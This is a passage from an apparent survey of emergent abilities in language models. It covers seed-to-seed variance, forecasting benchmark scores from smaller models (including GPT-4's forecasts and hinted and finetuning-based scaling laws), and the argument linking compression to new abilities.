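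A made-up example shows how misleading such a series can be. Suppose each training run either succeeds and scores 90% or fails and scores 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95%. The average score rises steadily from 14% to 39%, 65% and 86%. But someone who trains one model per size will see a single clean jump about 75% of the time. The jump will fall between the first and second sizes in 24% of cases, between the second and third in 36%, and between the third and fourth in 15%. In about 21% of cases, a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded.

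Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure of error, the highest loss on any token in each answer, averaged over the test. The addition runs still fell into two groups, so the two peaks are not just an effect of exact-match scoring.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so they instead took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU, most runs scored near zero on MMLU. With 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above, and with more than 20%, all of them scored around or above 25%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level consistently with 10% MMLU. Across seeds, the loss on MMLU answers was also clustered, while the distribution of loss on the training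 text had a single smooth peak.

Random guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a model scoring near zero isn't producing valid answers. The split in this experiment mostly reflects whether the model has relearned the multiple-choice format, rather than whether it knows the material. Most of the network had already been trained, so the 80 runs were much less independent than runs trained from scratch would be.

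A grammar experiment avoids both problems. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and an incorrect rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb. The rules give different results for sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Most models with three layers scored around 70% on such sentences. When models with six layers were trained from 80 random seeds, most scored 100%, and some scored zero because they had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently.

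### How much do seeds matter for ordinary language models?

The evidence from ordinary pretraining is mixed. In the Pythia runs, van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had sudden loss spikes during training. However, every model scored at chance on several of the harder tests, so those tests could not show differences between seeds.

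Baherwani and colleagues looked at individual tasks in the same 50 runs and found that the seed mattered. On their repetition task, which depends on learning the right attention patterns, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The two findings are compatible because a benchmark average can stay the same while the questions a model gets right change. On two science tests, Van der Wal and colleagues found that different seeds of the same model agreed at only about 0.5 on an index where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical answers.

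Larger models can also vary by seed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy differed widely among eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Substantial differences remained even when every run saw the data in the same order, although accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, was fairly stable. By contrast, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the point at which induction heads form varied little across three seeds.

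Larger size may reduce some of this randomness. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models' next-token predictions grew more alike again across random seeds late in training, while those of smaller models never did. But a model near the limit of what it can learn is always large by the standards of its time, and developers rarely have a second run to compare it with.

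### Predicting a probability of success

Given these results, a theory of emergence should predict the probability that a training run succeeds at each model size and the score to expect from a run that succeeds. Suppose a theory says only that an ability appears at 10 billion parameters. If 70% of runs succeed at that size and 40% succeed at half that size, a single run can't confirm or refute the theory.

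There may still be a sharp threshold in model capacity. In the addition experiment, successful runs first appeared at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. They interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most seeds still failed at those sizes, so inferring the minimum from a typical run would overestimate it. Even with 200 seeds the minimum is a little uncertain, because a model size with a true success rate of 1% would fail on all 200 about 13% of the time.

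The probability of success can also jump or fall. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as models became wider. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs kept improving throughout. In the grammar experiment, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80% when a tenth of the relevant training sentences had the nested structure that favours the correct rule. A theory would have to explain why the probability changes in these ways, beyond saying that the outcomes are random.

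Averages over many different models can't show whether abilities improve gradually or abruptly. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two sets of public models, 1,186 in one and 4,569 in the other. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size. This result is consistent with abilities always improving gradually, but also with each model improving abruptly and different models doing so at different sizes.

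Testing predicted probabilities takes many training runs. If one theory predicts a success rate of 70% and another predicts 50%, seven successes in ten runs favour the first by a factor of only 2.3, while 70 successes in 100 runs favour it by a factor of about 3,700. Doing that many runs is practical for small models. For the largest models, researchers may have to predict the outcome of a particular run from measurements made during training.

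### Checks to make before explaining a jump

Researchers who find a jump should first score the same outputs with a continuous measure that tracks the ability in question. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct option is a poor measure if it ignores the other options, because, as Du and colleagues note, a model can come to assign higher probability to right and wrong answers at the same time. The continuous measure also needs its own baseline for guessing, as the Brier score shows.

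The test should have enough questions to tell a score of 0.1% from zero, and it should be run on several model sizes or checkpoints close to the jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them and comparing questions of similar difficulty. If a jump disappears when the model no longer has to answer with a letter, the format probably caused it. Changing the format can also reduce noise. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) found that presenting multiple-choice questions as text to complete often reduced the variance in scores for models of around 7 billion parameters.

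Researchers need several seeds at each model size to tell whether every run changed or only the share of runs that succeed. They should publish the score for each run, because an average of 50% could mean that every run got half the questions right, or that half the runs got every question right and the rest got none right. If they have only one run per size, they should treat the size at which the jump appears as a single sample that might differ with another seed.

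Researchers who report a sudden jump should say how many curves they looked at. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families. That makes up to 88,000 possible curves, though they put the total at about a million. Some of these curves will look abrupt by chance, so a jump picked from so many should appear again in new runs before anyone builds a theory to explain it.

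## Forecasting benchmark scores from smaller models

A forecaster can predict a jump in a benchmark score without explaining what happens inside the network. She can test a series of small models, fit a curve to their scores and extend it to a much larger model. Developers have good reason to try this because a very large training run costs too much to repeat.

### From compute to loss to score

Loss changes more regularly with scale than test scores do, so many forecasters predict the loss first and then convert it into a score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, fit two equations for each task:

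$$L_{\text{task}} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L_{\text{task}} - L_0)}}$$

The first has the same form as the Chinchilla equation, but it predicts the loss on the task's correct answers instead of on general text. The second is an S-shaped curve. Accuracy starts at b, the score from guessing, and climbs towards a + b as the loss falls. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k, which is negative here, sets the steepness.

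On a hypothetical test with four options per question, where b = 0.25, a = 0.75, L₀ = 0.9 and k = −8, a model with a task loss of 0.9 scores 62.5%. An error of 0.05 in its predicted loss moves the predicted score by about 7 points. At a loss of 1.5, the curve is nearly flat and the model scores 25.6%. On 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score by more than the 0.6 points that separate this model from random guessing. A forecaster whose models are all on the flat part of the curve therefore can't tell where it will rise.

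Bhagia and colleagues trained their small models with about 1% of the target models' compute. They predicted the target models' accuracy to within 2 points on four tasks, but the average error over all eight tasks was about 4 points.

According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one model in the Delphi series, the open research project Marin registered its main forecast in advance. The team predicted the loss of its largest run, which used 10²³ operations, to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run. Forecasting benchmark scores was harder because Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations score near chance. The team fitted the relation between loss and score on other developers' models, which works only if the same relation holds for Delphi.

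The error bars on such forecasts may also be unreliable. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, in a simulation modelled on the Pythia models, standard 95% intervals contained the true loss only 61% of the time at scales beyond those used for fitting.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known forecasts of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction used no partial results from the run and was very accurate.

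OpenAI also registered a forecast for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, before training ended. Here the small models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast concerned the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and OpenAI found that its logarithm followed an approximate power law:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\right] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

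The left side is an average over a set of problems P, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. With logarithms, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%, so slow progress on hard problems becomes visible. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as accurate. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

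OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 count as advance predictions, but outsiders cannot verify the dates or the compute ratios, because OpenAI published the forecasts together with the outcomes and kept GPT-4's training compute secret. The method also requires every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. This excludes abilities that small models lack entirely, which are the ones people most want to forecast.

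The average logarithm of the pass rate also differs from the average pass rate, which is the score people usually quote. If the average logarithm is −1, the model might pass each problem 37% of the time, or it might always pass half of the problems and pass the other half 13.5% of the time, for an average pass rate of 57%.

### When a trend reverses

OpenAI gave an example of an ability that its methods did not capture. The task, Hindsight Neglect, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse. It asks whether someone was right to take a bet, which depends on the bet's expected value, the average result if the person could take it many times. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the prompt first shows several worked examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose. The final question breaks this pattern. For example, a man has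 a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and he wins. The expected value is −$88, so he was wrong to bet, even though he won.

Accuracy fell with size among OpenAI's earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who extrapolated from the earlier models would have predicted a still lower score for GPT-4. OpenAI noted that Wei and colleagues had recently reported a similar result. Researchers call a curve that falls and then rises U-shaped.

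The curve may turn because the examples fit two rules, "judge the bet by its expected value" and "judge it by how it turned out". A somewhat capable model may pick up the second, simpler rule, while a more capable one works out the first. This explanation does not predict the model size at which the curve turns, and it would have fitted just as well if GPT-4 had continued the decline.

### How many tasks follow a simple trend?

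In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common irregular trends are. They used results for 46 tasks published by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of many sizes on several collections of web text. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its scores fell close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential.

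Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose suddenly along an S-shaped curve. Many of these were standard tests, so irregular scaling wasn't limited to puzzles designed to make large models fail.

The 39% does not measure how often the two-step method succeeds, though. Lourie and colleagues count S-shaped curves as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, but Bhagia and colleagues fit that shape. The study also tested how well a line fitted the available models, not whether it would have predicted larger ones. It set no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so another reader might classify some borderline tasks differently.

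More worryingly, the trends could be changed just by changing the text used to measure loss. Comparing models trained on different text requires measuring their loss on a common text, and there is no obvious choice. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on C4 and models trained on another collection, RedPajama, followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training collection looked better.

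The trends also depended on the details of the test. In Gadre and colleagues' results, CommonsenseQA scores changed direction as loss fell, but in a second group's results they followed a clean trend. The groups used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options. The second group found no trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Forecasters therefore need to check that a trend holds in their own setup before relying on it.

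Averaging over tasks makes benchmark scores easier to forecast. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, the research organisation Epoch AI tested forecasts from compute on past results and reported moderate success for overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU. Individual tasks were less predictable, though forecasts still beat a simple average for each task. An accurate forecast of the overall score may be of little use to someone worried about one specific ability.

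### Multiple-choice scores depend on the wrong answers

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the irregularity to multiple-choice scoring. A scoring program takes the probability the model gives to the correct answer, among everything it could write next, and divides it by the total probability of all the listed options. The model gets the point if the correct option has the largest share.

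Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. A model can even go from right to wrong as the correct answer becomes more likely. For example, a larger model might raise the correct answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 while raising a tempting wrong answer's from 0.0005 to 0.02.

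Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and calculated, question by question, how closely each measure of performance followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for the listed options reduced that share to about 40%, and converting the result into right or wrong reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

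A score can change gradually and still be hard to forecast. The Brier score removed some jumps in Schaeffer's 2023 work with Miranda and Koyejo, but it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and it followed compute about as poorly as the correct option's share of the probability did.

These fluctuations need not cancel out over many questions, because probability that moves from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct answer. A better forecast would need a separate trend for every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which gives some hope for such a forecast, but that the probability on the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the correct one. They left the forecasting to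 others.

### Getting a signal from models that fail

When every available model scores at chance, extending the score curve can't predict when larger models will improve. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got more information from such models by finetuning them, which means training them a little further on examples of one task. Finetuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss, and therefore at a smaller scale, than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt. With more finetuning data, models began to beat chance at a still smaller scale.

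Snell and colleagues describe the score as flat until the pretraining loss L drops to a point E, after which it rises in a straight line. They then let E depend on D, the number of finetuning examples:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B \qquad\qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

B is the score before the rise, A is the slope of the rise, and k, α and C describe how finetuning shifts the point where the rise starts. The procedure is to finetune many checkpoints on different amounts of data, fit all the constants together, and then reduce D, the amount of finetuning data, to the few examples that fit in a prompt. The resulting E is the predicted starting point for models without finetuning.

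They fitted the equations to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and compared the forecasts with its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true starting point, and the forecasts for all four tasks were well within that limit. They then withheld the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. Forecasts succeeded with up to 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 2.3 times less on judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. Forecasts from still earlier checkpoints failed, some of them badly. The GSM8K figure is based on the earliest successful forecast, although a later one narrowly failed.

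The tolerance of 0.1 nats is also generous. Under the Chinchilla equation with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, lowering the loss from 2.17 to 2.07 takes about six times as much compute. If OpenLLaMA's loss behaves similarly, a forecast could pass even if its error in the starting point, measured in compute, is larger than the claimed forecasting range.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody could check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a hard programming test. They predicted that a larger model trained on the same data would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion.

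A newer method makes the test easier instead of training the model. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give models graded hints, for instance the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some words hidden. In a third version, they add the model's preferences for the next token to those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. They fit a single equation to all the results:

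$$\text{score} = \max\left(F,\ \ell + \frac{A - \ell}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}\right)$$

C is the base-10 logarithm of compute and H is the strength of the hint. F is the score of models too weak to make progress, and ℓ and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-shaped curve. Because the formula adds the terms for C and H, raising H by one unit has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂/β₁). Small models given strong hints can therefore stand in for large models given none, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

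The method predicted the 10²³-operation model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, using the third kind of hint and Delphi models trained on at most 10²⁰ operations. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across all the families and tests, including competition mathematics, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because scores near zero give an ordinary curve almost no information to fit. In one case the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%. The method also depends on having several seeds. With repeated runs at most sizes, the average error on the Delphi forecasts was 3.3 points, and with one run per size it was 10.2. All the target models already existed when the forecasts were made. The hints also require a correct worked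 solution for each problem.

### Learned predictors and tiny models

A neural network can also learn the shape of the curve from past training runs. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the histories of 144 runs. It takes a model's test scores from the first fifth of a run, along with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task, even though those curves used the true future loss. It also predicted scores well for models larger than any in its training data and for one that was not a pure transformer.

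On the 57 of 66 tasks that are MMLU subjects, the S-shaped curves had an error of 3.6 points, barely better than the 3.9 points from always guessing the average score from the training runs. The learned predictor's error was 2.0 points. About 90% of its overall gain came from applying a flexible model to past scores, and only about 10% from the token probabilities. This suggests it would predict an ability poorly if the ability showed no sign in the first fifth of a run. Hu and colleagues tested only classification tasks, where the model chooses among given answers.

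Researchers may also have been training their small models with poorly chosen settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of training settings, such as learning rate, they tried at each size. They could see no law with 4 or 16 combinations per size. A law appeared with 64, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model. Small models need this many trials because good settings are rarer for them. Only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

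Some of the irregular curves in earlier studies may therefore reflect poorly tuned settings. But careful tuning did not make distant extrapolation reliable. Laws fitted to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged farther away, mainly because the samples gave very different estimates of the loss floor. The study also used loss as a stand-in for ability, which assumes that the training data stay the same.

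### What a theory of mechanism has to beat

A successful extrapolation shows that a trend holds over a certain range but not why, so it doesn't show where the trend will stop. Before GPT-4, the falling scores on Hindsight Neglect did not indicate the model size at which they would start rising. Earlier laws had also not been tested on hard reasoning benchmarks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out.

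Still, these forecasts set a standard for theories about circuits, world models or quanta. If a theorist predicts a Delphi model's GSM8K score to within 5 points from a thousandth of its compute, her theory has no advantage over a fitted curve that came within 3. She could do better by predicting that the trend will reverse on a particular task at a particular model size, or how the curve will move when developers remove some kind of text from the training data.

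Snell and colleagues do not know whether finetuning speeds up a change that further pretraining would have caused anyway or brings out an ability the model already has. The fitted curve is the same in both cases, so only experiments inside the network can distinguish them. If the model already has the ability, the components behind it should be present before finetuning, and disabling them at that point should make the finetuned model worse. If finetuning builds the components, they should be missing at first and appear as the score rises.

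## Compression: arguing from lower loss to new abilities

Forecasters can predict test scores from loss without knowing why scores rise as loss falls. The compression explanation for this rise starts with the undisputed identity between loss and code length. It adds the much bolder claim that a short enough code requires knowledge of whatever produced the text.

### Loss as code length

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. A method called arithmetic coding turns the text into one binary number. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. She keeps the part that belongs to the true token, which is half of the interval. She divides that part among the possible second tokens and keeps a quarter of it, then keeps four fifths of what is left. The final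 interval has a width of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1, and picking out a number inside it takes about −log₂ 0.1 = 3.3 bits. A receiver with the same model can divide the interval in the same way, see where the number falls and recover the text exactly. In general,

$$\text{code length} \approx -\log_2 \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) = \sum_i -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The right-hand side is the training loss summed over the text, in bits instead of nats. If a better model gave the second token a probability of 0.5, the code would be one bit shorter. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) notes that with exact arithmetic the method wastes at most a bit or two on the whole text. The identity also works in reverse, so any compression program can serve as a predictor that gives higher probability to continuations that add fewer bits to the compressed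 file.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea to Claude Shannon's 1948 work. Since then, researchers have proposed text compression as a test of machine intelligence, and the Hutter Prize has offered money for compressing Wikipedia.

### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the bolder claim in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a model that predicts their writing well enough should have to infer these. Sutskever thought such a model might surpass the people it learned from by extrapolating how a much more capable imaginary person would act.

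A long table of sums illustrates the argument. Someone who knows the rule for addition needs to store only the numbers being added, because the answers follow from them. Any code that also stores the answers is longer than necessary.

Sutskever gave a more careful version in a talk later that year, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. He started from a puzzle. When developers train a model on labelled examples of a task, theorems guarantee that it will do well on new examples of the same kind, provided that it fits its training data and has few enough adjustable parts. Nothing similar covers a model that trains on plain text and then has to do something else. To fill the gap, he imagined two files, X for the plain text and Y for the task. A good compressor should need no more space for the two files together than for each separately:

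$$|C(X \text{ and } Y)| \le |C(X)| + |C(Y)|$$

Any space saved by compressing two files together comes from structure they share. If plain text X takes 100 megabytes alone, task data Y takes 2 and both together take 100.5, then X already contained three quarters of the information needed to encode Y. A better compressor finds more of this shared structure, so the plain text helps it more with the task.

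The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. Another compressor's output can be shorter than this by at most the length of that compressor's own program, because the compressor and its output could be combined into a program that outputs the data. No computer can find the shortest program in general, but Sutskever suggested that training a neural network is a miniature version of the search. A network is a small computer, and gradient descent searches through the programs it can run.

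### Which regularities come first?

This is a good argument about an ideal compressor. A real network has limited size and training, so it captures some regularities and misses others, and the fact that loss equals code length doesn't determine which.

Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit that a model can predict only by doing arithmetic. Guessing among ten digits gives a loss of 3.3 bits, so learning arithmetic reduces the loss by 3.3 bits per 10,000 tokens. For a model with a loss of 2.8 bits per token, this is about 0.01% of the total. The model could get the same reduction by becoming very slightly better at punctuation. Two models with almost the same loss can therefore differ completely in their ability to do arithmetic.

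*Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, a forum post about Sutskever's talk, reports another objection, raised by the audience. The order of the data affects the training of a neural network but not Kolmogorov complexity.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defends the link between compression and comprehension, but accepts that compression alone does not establish what a compressor has understood. Its example is a program that makes .zip files. Few people would say the program understands the text it compresses, but the paper replies that it is sensitive to some structure in that text. Sutskever's argument also doesn't specify which abilities should appear or at what loss, so Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection to unfalsifiable claims about scale applies to it. Researchers can use probes to investigate whether a model represents the reality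 behind its text.

### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues used language models to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. These are some of the compressed sizes, as percentages of the original:

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general-purpose program | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
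| FLAC, designed for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. The result for Wikipedia follows from the identity, since a model with a low loss on text must compress text well. But a low loss on text doesn't imply the results for images and speech, because Chinchilla was trained on web text, code and books. Delétang and colleagues think the model adapts to the new kind of data while processing it. The small transformer more than doubled the size of the images, so a model that compresses Wikipedia well does not necessarily compress images well.

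A good compression rate also does not strongly guarantee good generated samples, as Delétang and colleagues note. When they had Chinchilla fill in the right half of photographs, the results were less noisy than gzip's but still incoherent.

The table also leaves out the size of the models. The receiver needs a copy of the model, and at two bytes per parameter Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. Including the model raises the figure for Wikipedia from 8.3% to about 14,000%. This matters because Sutskever's argument concerns short descriptions, and a model that stores much of its data in its parameters does not provide one. Delétang and colleagues found that, for any fixed amount of data, models above a certain size compressed worse once their parameters were counted. The sender could instead transmit the training program and let the receiver train the same model as the data arrive. This gives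 better results for large networks, but it required too much compute for them to try.

### Compression and benchmark scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that compress text better are also more capable. It compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. Nineteen models were general-purpose, and the other 12 specialized in code or mathematics and were tested only in their own area. Huang and colleagues measured compression on recent web pages, code and mathematics papers that the models were unlikely to have seen. They used bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently.

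The correlation between average score and bits per character was −0.93, where −1 would mean that scores fall in a perfectly straight line as the code gets longer. Scores typically differed from the line by 3.1 percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. Single benchmarks also fitted well, which Huang and colleagues had not expected. The correlation was −0.95 for the trivia test TriviaQA and −0.89 for MMLU.

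The study could have counted against the compression explanation by finding little or no correlation. But nobody had predicted how close to a straight line the results would be, and the researchers had to make choices along the way, such as leaving Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the fit for mathematics because of signs that they had trained on some of the benchmark questions. That was reasonable, but the excluded models also generally scored above the line.

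A correlation across finished models cannot show that better compression causes higher scores. Developers who spend more on computing and data usually get both better compression and higher scores, so anything else that improves with spending would also correlate with the scores. An experimenter has to change one factor at a time to separate the effect of compression from the effects of those other factors.

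The study also can't show when an ability appears or which abilities come first. Huang and colleagues chose well-trained models, and they warn that their findings may not hold for models in which the tested abilities have yet to emerge. The correlation was also much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. A model's ability to compress text that resembles the test is therefore a better predictor of its score than its ability to compress text in general.

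### Do models with the same loss have the same abilities?

Du and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by training more than 30 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints of the three largest runs on 12 benchmarks. At the same loss, models of different sizes had almost the same scores. On TriviaQA, the correlation between score and loss was −0.994.

On four harder tests, it was between −0.83 and −0.90 because scores did not improve at first. These were MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The loss threshold was about 2.2 on all four, for models of all three sizes. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If η is the threshold loss and the amount of training data is fixed, the scaling law gives the model size at which the ability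 should appear:

$$N \ge N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Here L∞ is the loss floor, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. This would be a useful forecast if we could calculate η in advance, but Du and colleagues read the value of 2.2 off their graphs. Their evidence is still better than an account of a single run, because all three model sizes started to improve at 2.2, when the second and third could have started at a different loss. The 28 smaller models add little on this point, because all of them stayed close to chance on the four tests.

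Du and colleagues kept the training text fixed. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined how much it matters, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They changed one ingredient at a time, retrained the model and compared its loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. The two losses followed a curve of the form

$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

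where the two E terms are the floors and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size, its context length or most training settings left the curve where it was. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, barely moved it. Changing the training data moved it a long way.

Two of their models, both transformers with 417 million parameters, show the size of the effect. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other on C4, a broader collection. Both had an average loss of 3.58 over five collections of general text. On the correct answers to test questions, the FineWeb-Edu model had an average loss of 4.04 and the C4 model 4.78. Nearly all of the gap came from MMLU, where the losses were 2.24 and 5.33. On HellaSwag, the C4 model did slightly better. Some of the MMLU gap may reflect familiarity with exam-style writing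 rather than knowledge of the subjects.

This is strong evidence against the simplest compression account, in which training history makes no difference. The account holds across model sizes and designs, but only when the training data are the same. A text collection closer to MMLU than these five would probably have separated the models, so a defender could reply that the wrong text was compressed. But the more closely the text resembles the test, the less the explanation adds. If the text is the test itself, the claim is only that models that predict the right answers well tend to get them right.

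Even with fixed data, Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results concern loss on the correct answers, not accuracy. Their Mamba models followed the curve on ARC Challenge but never scored above chance.

### Arora and Goyal's theory of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) tried to explain part of how lower loss leads to new abilities. They take the scaling law as given and derive how a model's skills must change as its loss falls.

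Arora and Goyal start from the excess loss, the part above the scaling law's floor, which shrinks proportionally much faster than the total. With the corrected Chinchilla equation, total losses of 2.63, 2.17 and 1.97 correspond to excess losses of 0.81, 0.35 and 0.15. They use the approximation that increasing both parameters and data tenfold halves the excess.

They then link the excess loss to misunderstanding. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", any reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of one bit on that question. The whole bit is excess, because a reader who is certain of the answer has no loss.

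The theory treats language as a huge number of text pieces, each from a paragraph to a few pages long. Understanding a piece requires k skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or knowing that demonstrations can turn violent. The theory assumes these skills are drawn at random from a long list, so joining every piece to its skills gives a random graph. Each piece comes with multiple-choice questions that test understanding, and Arora and Goyal assume that the average loss on these questions closely tracks the excess loss on ordinary text. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on the pieces joined to that skill.

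A low average error could still hide complete failure on many skills, if the errors all fell on the same ones. The random graph limits this, because every piece that the model gets wrong involves other skills too. Suppose a model fails on a share θ of the pieces. Then at least a share 1 − α of skills have a failure rate of at most βθ, for any α and β that satisfy

$$k\theta\left[\alpha\beta\log_2\beta + (1-\alpha\beta)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha}\right] > H(\theta)$$

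where H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ). For example, if each piece needs eight skills and the model fails on 10% of pieces, at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of no more than about 31%. If the model fails on only 5% of pieces, that limit drops to about 17%.

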